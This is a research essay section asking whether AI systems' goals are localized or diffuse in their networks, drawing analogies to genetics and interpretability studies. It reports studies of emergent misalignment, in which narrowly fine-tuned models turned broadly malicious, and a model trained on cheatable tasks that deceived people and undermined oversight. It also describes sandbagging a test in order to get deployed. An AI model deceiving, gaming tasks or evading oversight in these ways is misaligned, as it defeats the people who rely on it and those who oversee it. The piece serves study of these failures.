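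The advantage was largest for diseases of the blood, metabolism, hormones and lungs, which are far from the behavior that Turkheimer writes about. He notes that discoveries of rare mutations in schizophrenia have not led to any new drugs. For divorce, nobody has found a drug target at all. PCSK9 also leaves most of the variation in cholesterol unexplained, so a gene can be a good drug target without explaining why people differ.

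Drinking is an intermediate case. Turkheimer regards alcohol use as a psychological and cultural matter, but makes an exception for the gene ALDH2. A variant common in East Asia slows the breakdown of a toxic product of alcohol. Carriers flush and feel ill when they drink, so they tend to drink less. Disulfiram, a drug prescribed for alcohol dependence since around 1950, produces the same reaction by blocking the enzyme this gene encodes. It works mainly when someone makes sure the patient takes it.

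## Are the goals of AI systems localized or diffuse in their networks?

People usually learn what an AI system's goals are the way they learn about most human traits, by watching what it does. A behaviorally defined goal is one that observers attribute to a system because of what it reliably does or chooses, without reference to its internals. For example, a maze-running program that heads for a piece of cheese wherever it is placed has reaching the cheese as one of its goals. Researchers can record and change any number inside such a program, which geneticists cannot do with a person. AI researchers have found small sets of numbers that, when changed, drastically alter what a system does, but they have seldom shown that a goal depends on those numbers alone.

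### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are numbers the network learns in training. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It has billions of weights, which stay the same while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they change with every word. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and has one activation at a time.

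In today's language models, the layers communicate through a shared list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Mathematically, the list is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. If *h* is the list and *d* is a direction of length 1, researchers measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To steer the model, they change the list as it passes through:

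h′ = h + αd

A positive α pushes the model toward the concept, and a negative one pushes it away.

Many researchers believe that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts directions that overlap slightly, a hypothesis called superposition. Spaces with many dimensions have room for many such directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 1 means identical. If 20 other concepts are active at full strength, together they change the reading of any one concept by about 0.07, which hardly matters. If 4,000 are active, the interference is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

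It would also make single neurons hard to understand. Anthropic (2023) called most neurons unsuitable units for human study because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. To get around this, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large dictionary.

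### Reading, changing and tracing a goal

Researchers who ask whether a goal is localized may be asking any of three questions:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can one read the goal from a few activations? | Predicting from those activations alone what the system will pursue |
| Can one change the goal through a few components? | Altering the components and seeing the system pursue something else |
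| Can one trace the goal to a few weights? | Showing that those weights account for the goal, while the rest of the network supplies only general abilities |

The components that show a network's goal, the components that can be edited to change its behavior, and the components the goal depends on can differ. In a car, the speedometer shows the speed without affecting it. A driver can turn the car with the steering wheel alone, but a full explanation of why it turns would also include the steering column, the axles and the tires. If editing a few components changes what a network does, those components are like the steering wheel, and the goal may still depend on much of the rest of the network.

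### Where facts are stored and where edits work

Early research on stored facts showed that these answers can differ widely. Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a language model stores a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then repeated the noisy run with the original activations restored in a few neighboring layers. If this raised the probability to 0.462, restoring those layers would have recovered half of the lost probability, which is a tracing effect of 0.5.

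In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the size of the tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict how well a fact could be edited there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, had learned, and replaced each with a false one. Their main editing method, ROME, changes a single matrix of weights in one layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success).

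Edits at every layer tested except the last came within 4 percent of the maximum possible success on average, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to predict. This makes the lack of correlation less surprising, but it also means that a researcher can overwrite a fact at almost any layer. When Hase and colleagues designed a version of the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect did help predict success, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

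A fact can also be spread across many neurons and still be intelligible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons to see what it took to make a model get a fact wrong. They usually had to switch off many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

### A network with two goals

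A small maze-solving network gives more direct evidence about goals than research on facts does. Its trainers rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the top right corner of the maze. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the basis of this behavior inside the network, which has 3.5 million weights.

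The researchers began with about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances, such as the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, they could predict its choice with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for always guessing "cheese". By the behavioral definition, the network therefore has at least two goals, and which one it pursues depends partly on the maze.

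About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 in which the high values follow the cheese around the maze. They tested these 11 by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

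Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to a high value, leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to each step on the way to the chosen square. In small mazes, this score averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network, which they did not find, must also respond to the cheese.

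Researchers can thus read the target from a few activations and partly change it by editing one, but nobody has traced either goal to particular weights. It is debatable whether the edit changes a goal at all. The network was already going to where the cheese was, and the edit makes it act as if the cheese were somewhere else, which is more like moving the cheese than giving the network something new to pursue.

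### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on a finished model, could change a language model's behavior in situations very different from the training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

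In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurdly wrong advice, and training on correct advice had no effect.

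Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score conveys much less information than 6,000 written examples. From this they inferred that general malice is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. After the training on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the effect completely.

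The change to the weights can be very simple. According to Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion weights, and with adapters of rank one. An adapter is an addition to a matrix of weights. At rank one, it has the form

ΔW = b aᵀ

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. When the layer receives an input *x*, the adapter adds *b* multiplied by the overlap between *a* and *x*. All it can do is push the activations along the one direction *b*, more strongly for some inputs than for others. Soligo and colleagues found, again according to Vetter and colleagues, that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data develop similar directions for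 misalignment.

Such an adapter can be described compactly, but it changes nearly all of the 16.8 million weights a little. It also depends on later parts of the network to turn a push along *b* into a plan to rob a bank. The experiment therefore shows that a very simple change can switch the behavior on, but not that a few weights contain it.

### Personas as features

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of the model. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model toward each of these features and chose the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of the answers coherent.

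Steering toward any of the ten directions made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most powerful one represents what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average activity on the test prompts was enough to tell the misaligned models from the others. Researchers can therefore read and change this disposition through one direction out of 2.1 million. Earlier work had found that a few directions account for other broad behaviors, such as toxicity and refusals.

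Wang and colleagues chose ten features because those had the strongest effects, and did not show that the other features contribute nothing, so their result doesn't establish that the disposition consists of only ten. Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four smaller models whose weights are public, after fine-tuning them on harmful medical, legal and security advice. Fine-tuning alone made between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. Of about 30 promising features in each model, a fifth produced misalignment when steered, and one of these produced it in 62 percent of answers. Random features from the same pool of changed features almost never did, so pushing a model hard in just any direction does not make it malicious.

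The features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the most effective ones to steer, much as the place where a fact seems to be stored is not the best place to edit it. In two of the four models, steering away from the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently realign the fine-tuned versions. The features also produced different kinds of misalignment. In response to the same prompt, one made a model declare that everyone should worship it, another made it lay down rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced rhetoric about mobilizing the masses. Misalignment here looks more like several dispositions that a grader scores the same way than a single disposition.

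Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find such directions because they don't require a dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers start with a description of a trait in ordinary language and automatically collect two sets of activations, one from when the model shows the trait and one from when it does not. The persona vector is the average of the first set minus the average of the second. Researchers can use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. A later team made ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of human personality, and found that they could combine traits by adding the vectors. However, the method would produce a single vector even if a trait depended on hundreds of separate mechanisms, each shifting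 the activations a little.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions the neurons had acquired during the original training. This supports Wang and colleagues' guess that the malicious persona is already in the model and that narrow training only makes it more active. If so, the weights behind the persona mostly predate fine-tuning, and researchers who examine only what fine-tuning changed will miss them.

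### What the methods leave out

A dictionary of features never reproduces a model's activations exactly. Researchers measure the gap by adding up the squared differences between the original and reconstructed activations and dividing by the activations' total variance. If a dictionary explains 80 percent of the variance, the part it misses has a typical size of √0.2, or about 45 percent of the typical variation in the activations. Steering a feature does not change this remainder, and nobody knows what is in it. Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a small component may matter a great deal for a particular decision. So even if Wang and colleagues found the ten most powerful features in their dictionary, the model could contain more powerful directions that the dictionary lacks.

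The features may partly reflect the method used to find them. Researchers have trained dictionaries on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often cannot show whether a dictionary has captured anything a network learned. Steering experiments that use random features as a control, like those of Vetter and colleagues, are much better evidence.

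Tracing a whole computation is harder than finding a direction. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Anthropic followed the steps its model Claude took to reach particular answers. The method captured only part of the computation, and some of what it captured could have been an artifact of the tools. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the results.

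Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The reasons given are mainly practical. As models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, reading their output may catch fewer problems, and the company increasingly needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Lindsey also says that a complete explanation has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unstated misaligned intentions. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These decisions are weak evidence that goals are diffuse, because they largely reflect what safety work needs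 now, and a goal could be compact and still hard to find.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. If one compact component controlled a model's honesty everywhere, training the model to be honest in one setting should tend to make it honest in others. But some training does carry over to new settings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

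How widely a change in behavior spreads is also only indirect evidence of where its basis lies in the network. A rank-one adapter could produce a very narrow change if its list *a* overlapped with only a few inputs, and a change to thousands of neurons could affect everything the model does. Still, the narrow results are evidence against the idea that each of a model's values has a single control that ordinary training finds and adjusts.

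### Are single neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

The case for dictionaries depends on neurons being too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that neurons mostly aren't that tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition at OpenAI and now thinks the field misread it. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron that responds to cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

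Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated arise because a neuron branches out as the network learns. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

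Other studies support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than dictionary features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Under their stricter measure, responding to unrelated inputs isn't enough to make a neuron tangled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to both John the Evangelist and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

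Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied the technical evidence for Cammarata's essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each word to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

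The most detailed reply comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extends the test to 23 models. It allows the same 2.9 percent rise in error and measures how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or word fragment). Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises about twentyfold. The number rises in the other families too:

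| Model family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert out of their count. With it included, their model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. This reply doesn't test whether 90 percent of neurons have one main job, but it shows that a "sparse" set can still include hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single word.

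testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted to understand networks partly in order to anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. *Media Monitor* also reports two blunter reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01 percent.

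Even if Cammarata is right, clean neurons would not make goals localized. A neuron is clean if a person can say what it does, while a goal is localized if a small part of the network accounts for it. A goal could depend on 100,000 neurons, each with one obvious job, and still be diffuse. Clean neurons would still help, because researchers could follow a diffuse goal through the network without first translating the network into something else.

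### Personas and goals

Nearly all the evidence for compact control in language models concerns personas, the kind of character a model plays when it answers. Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, collecting 30 answers to each. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, including "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. These tests can show that a model will describe plans for tyranny when asked, but they don't measure whether it would seek power while doing someone's accounts.

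A persona can still shape goals. If one direction in a model makes it talk like a villain, and the model acts as it talks, that direction could affect what it pursues in many situations at once. A result from Wang and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about this inference. When they trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, it did not become broadly misaligned on their prompts, but it did deceive people and undermine oversight more often. Testing with those prompts alone would have missed these behaviors, which matter more in a system that acts on its own.

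Before saying that a system pursues a goal across situations, we would want to see it reach the same result by different means, work around obstacles, and give up other things for that result. Of the systems described here, only the maze network was tested on anything like this. It has two goals whose influence depends on the maze, and researchers have only partly found its redundant representations. It is also tiny, with 3.5 million weights, while a model with 350 billion has 100,000 times as many.

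A better experiment would start with an agent that researchers have trained to pursue a known goal, such as maximizing sales in a set of simulated businesses. They would use half of the simulations to look for a few components that seem to control the goal, then edit those components to substitute another goal, such as minimizing waste. They would test the edited agent in the other half, where the businesses call for quite different actions. If it reduced waste as skillfully as it had raised sales, that would be strong evidence that a few components control a goal. If it only sold less, the researchers would have damaged an ability. If it talked about waste but continued to maximize sales, they would have changed its persona but not its goal.

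## How much can the genetic case tell us about AI goals?

Until researchers run experiments like that, they have to judge from indirect evidence whether goals are localized. The history of genetics is one possible source of such evidence. The argument goes like this:

1. People identify both traits and behaviorally defined goals from the outside, by what an organism or a system does.
2. Both arise in systems of very many connected parts, which natural selection or training has adjusted without anyone designing the result.
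3. Most heritable traits turned out to be diffuse.
4. So the goals of AI systems may be diffuse too.

The first premise matters because a label that people apply from the outside doesn't have to correspond to any single thing inside, as Turkheimer's example of divorce shows.

The second premise would help most if dense connections make effects diffuse for the same reason in genomes and AI models. *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* (Frank, 2017) observes that an engineer would design a simpler system for regulating genes than the one that evolved. The evolved system may be more complex because dense wiring gives most changes a small effect, which lets selection improve a trait in small steps. Frank argues that artificial deep networks benefit from dense wiring in the same way. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* likewise describes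 AI models as huge numbers of components with countless weak connections, and links this complexity to their power. But simulations by Aguirre and colleagues suggest that gene networks may be less dense than Frank's account implies.

The third premise is true of most traits, but to very different degrees. Cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, urate partly on one strong locus, and height on thousands of weak ones. Even if the analogy were perfect, it wouldn't tell us which of these traits an AI system's goals resemble. A goal that draws on many abilities looks more like educational attainment than like urate. But developers can train a network directly for one outcome, whereas evolution never selected people for years of schooling.

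### Who has compared genomes with networks?

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) makes the most detailed comparison, likening the genome to a kind of neural network called a variational autoencoder. One trained on pictures of horses learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and to expand the list back into a picture. It can then generate new pictures of horses. Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is likewise a compressed description, which a developing embryo expands into an organism. In their model, genes are the nodes of a network, and its weights are the strengths with which regulatory molecules bind to their targets. Evolution sets these weights.

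They use AI to explain genetics and don't discuss AI goals, but one of their arguments bears on the question. Breeders can change one trait and leave the others alone, which is puzzling if most variants affect many traits. They explain this by "emergent modularity", meaning that variants that each affect many traits can have separable effects in combination. Some networks that generate faces work this way, so a user can change a face's age or add glasses without changing anything else. A trait can therefore be spread across many variants and still be adjusted on its own, if one changes many variants together in the right proportions.

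In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the omnigenic model to other sciences in Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*. He suggested asking whether an outcome is "oligocausal", with a few big causes, or "massively polycausal". A firm's success, for example, might depend mainly on a talented chief executive, or on a million details such as whether one person in marketing hands in reports on time. The essay doesn't mention AI, but it explains why genetics recovered from its failed search for single genes. The genome is a finite list of discrete units, so geneticists could measure all of it. A network's weights are also a finite list, and anyone who has the network already has the value of every weight.

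Direct comparisons between genomes and AI systems are mostly brief. *From genotypes to organisms*, a 2020 review of how genes produce organisms, compares the omnigenic model with artificial neural networks because researchers in both fields want to know how complex behavior emerges from thousands or millions of simple parts. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), the AI researcher Daniel Tan wrote that he wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, but studying its internal mechanisms had told him little about them. He compared using that approach for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene, which he said is powerful when it works but often slower than testing treatments.

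*Generalization as the Great Leap in Evolvability* (Frank, 2026) goes further by treating regulatory connections as parameters, the history of selection as training data, and new environments as test data. Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation will cope better with new challenges, as larger neural networks often do. The paper presents no new data, and it concerns how well a system generalizes rather than where its goals are.

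These works show that people in both fields find the comparison useful. None of them tests whether AI goals are diffuse, which would provide much stronger evidence.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The biggest difference between the two fields is the question each one studies. A GWAS explains why people differ, while the question about AI is what produces behavior in one network. As Lewontin argued, an answer to one need not answer the other. Imagine a factory that makes 10,000 thermostats. In each one, the dial alone sets the target temperature, and the factory sets every dial to 20 degrees. The rooms they control will still differ slightly in temperature because of tiny differences in springs, wires and sensors. A study of the thermostats would find that the temperature differences have many small causes and that the dial explains none of them, because all the dials are set alike.

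The closest AI counterpart of a GWAS would be a comparison of thousands of separately trained networks. Even if their behavior differed for thousands of small reasons, each network could still have something like a single control for that behavior. Experiments that turn down genes one at a time in cells are a better guide to how one network works, because they show what each gene does in a working cell. In leukemia cells, most of these knockdowns had no measurable effect on other genes.

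Genes also act through development. An embryo has to build the machinery that reads its genome, and Mitchell and Cheney point out that this machinery changes with every new type of cell. Years of growth and experience then separate a person's genes from what the person does. A network's weights take part directly in computing every output, so they are more like the connections between a person's nerve cells than like genes. On this view, the genome's counterpart would be the code that sets up and runs training. Effects have less opportunity to spread between a weight and a behavior than between a gene and a behavior, though they can still spread through the many layers of a large network.

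Natural selection makes traits look more diffuse than their biology is, because it keeps most variants with large effects from becoming common. Training has no obvious counterpart. In its basic form, it changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change would reduce the network's error, so it doesn't remove weights for having large effects. Many developers add a penalty that shrinks large weights, but a small weight can still have a large effect if later layers amplify it. We should therefore not expect the part of the diffuseness that comes from selection to carry over to networks.

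AI researchers can also create or remove links between a model's dispositions by training, while geneticists have no comparable way to change which traits a person's genes affect. Changing one disposition in a model often changes others, which looks like pleiotropy. In a summary of work by the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes a model that researchers had taught to prefer owls. It then generated number sequences that seemed meaningless, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs* created a link by attaching a small adapter that brings out the malicious persona, freezing it, and training the rest of the model underneath it to love owls. Later training on harmful data then brought out the love of owls along with the malice. Used the other way, the method made models less likely to become broadly malicious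 after narrow training.

### How much does access help?

AI researchers can alter any weight in a neural network and measure its behavior again in exactly the same situation. Geneticists needed 5.4 million people to map the common variants for height, and they still can't edit those variants in a person to see what happens. If a goal is diffuse, AI researchers should be able to find that out much faster.

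*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, treats biology as the best guide to large networks and doubts that it matters much that networks are easier to inspect. It argues that nobody can predict a system this complex without running it, however good the data on its parts. A reader replied that useful predictions can be much coarser. Nobody can foresee each move of the chess program AlphaZero, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI system checks whether it is still in training and that the result affects much of what it does. The reply seems right about goals, since knowing a system's goal means knowing roughly where it is heading and doesn't require predicting every step.

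Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how the image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook argue that complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into working parts and intervening on each. They allow that a part may be spread over many neurons.

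The results of an intervention can still be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed its Claude Mythos model's representation of being in a test. Some kinds of misbehavior rose modestly, but nobody could tell whether the experiment had removed 1 percent or 100 percent of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true effect might be much larger. In another experiment, blocking features for security risks and unsafe code made the model act more aggressively, apparently because those features had helped restrain it.

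### A compact variable that many weights influence

The omnigenic model suggests a third possibility besides localized and diffuse goals. A network might contain a counterpart of core genes, a compact internal variable that millions of weights influence and that directs what the network pursues. The genetic evidence can't show that this hypothesis is true of networks.

Suppose an agent computes a number *G* for each option, estimating how well the option serves its goal, and picks the option with the highest *G*. Many weights would contribute to *G*, so the goal would be spread across them. But anyone with access to *G* could read it to learn what the agent was after, or set it to redirect the agent. *G* might be a direction in the activations rather than a single neuron, like the combined directions that Mitchell and Cheney describe.

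Researchers could test this hypothesis by altering weights that feed into *G* until the agent's choices change, and then restoring *G* to its original values. If the original choices return, those weights were acting through *G*; otherwise, they also affect the choices in some other way. This test follows the formal definition of core genes.

The best candidate so far is the toxic persona direction in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls a "misaligned persona" feature. But steering shows only that the direction influences behavior, not that other influences have to act through it. A persona is also not a goal.

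Genetics also provides two reasons for caution. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* reports that, for most traits, researchers still don't know the core genes or how other genes affect them. A variable can also track a process without controlling it, as the activity of the autophagy genes seems to do in blood cells.

### One label, several mechanisms

A search for the basis of a goal can also go wrong because the goal is several things. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scheme from research on animals that divides deception into three kinds, which a single "deception" score would mix together. In passive deception, an animal merely gives off a misleading signal, as with camouflage. In conditioned deception, it repeats a misleading behavior that has paid off before. Tactical deception involves working out what others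 will believe. An AI agent would be using tactical deception if it deliberately did badly on a test because it reasoned that this would get it deployed.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) notes that in humans, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism lead to similar antisocial behavior through different motives. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a language model's sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is a mixture of simpler traits. Researchers would find a direction for sycophancy and see whether a weighted sum of directions for simpler traits reproduces it. They would then remove the combined direction and see whether the sycophancy stops.

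Heterogeneity can make localized mechanisms look diffuse. If half of a model's deceptive answers came from one small mechanism and half from another, switching off the first would remove only half of the deception. A researcher who expected a single cause might conclude that the rest was spread across the network. Researchers should check whether a behavior has several distinct kinds before they measure how concentrated its causes are.

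### A measurement that could decide

One could settle much of this by measuring how much of a change in behavior the most important 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of a network's components account for. Researchers could extend the experiment with sales and waste by training two copies of one network, one for each goal. They would rank the components by how much each seems to contribute to the difference between the copies. Then they would transplant the top-ranked components from the waste copy into the sales copy and compute

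share = (B_k − B_sales) / (B_waste − B_sales)

Here B is how often a copy chooses the low-waste option when it conflicts with sales, and B_k is that rate for the sales copy after the transplant. As before, they would use separate simulations for the search and the test.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the sales copy chooses the low-waste option 10 percent of the time and the waste copy 90 percent. If transplanting the top 0.1 percent of weights raises the sales copy's figure to 66 percent, the share is 56/80, or 70 percent. Three imaginary networks might give these results:

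| Invented example | Top 0.1% of weights | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, familiar situations | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Network A, new situations | 66% | 82% | 93% |
| Network B, familiar situations | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Network B, new situations | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Network C, familiar situations | 3% | 12% | 45% |
| Network C, new situations | 2% | 11% | 43% |

In network A, a small part of the weights accounts for most of the difference between the goals. In network B, the researchers have found habits that suit the familiar businesses rather than the goal. In network C, the goal is spread across the weights. To test whether network C also has a compact variable for the goal, the researchers would repeat the measurement with directions in the activations. If 0.1 percent of the directions transferred 70 percent of the change in new situations, many weights would be acting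 through a few variables.

The ranking is the hardest step, because the effects of components don't always add up. If two components can each do the same job, switching off either one alone does nothing, so both look unimportant. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* reports a large bias of this kind in networks trained on gene activity in single cells, and describes it as likely to matter for language models too. Researchers would therefore have to transplant the top-ranked components together instead of adding up their separate effects. They would also need to transplant random sets of the same size for comparison, and check that the altered agent could still run a business.

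Some existing work comes close to this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) already requires evidence that changing a feature changes the related behavior before anyone says the feature represents a concept. *WASD* (2026) searches for small sets of neurons that are sufficient for a behavior, but its search relies on rules of thumb, so it can miss a smaller set that would also work. The measurement proposed here could miss a small set in the same way. A high share for the top 0.1 percent would show that the difference is localized, but a low share might mean only that the ranking was poor.

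Comparing two copies, like GWAS, can detect only differences. If both copies used the same machinery for weighing options, the comparison would miss it, however much each goal depended on it. Researchers could look for such machinery by disabling parts of a single copy and checking whether the agent stopped pursuing its goal but kept its other abilities.
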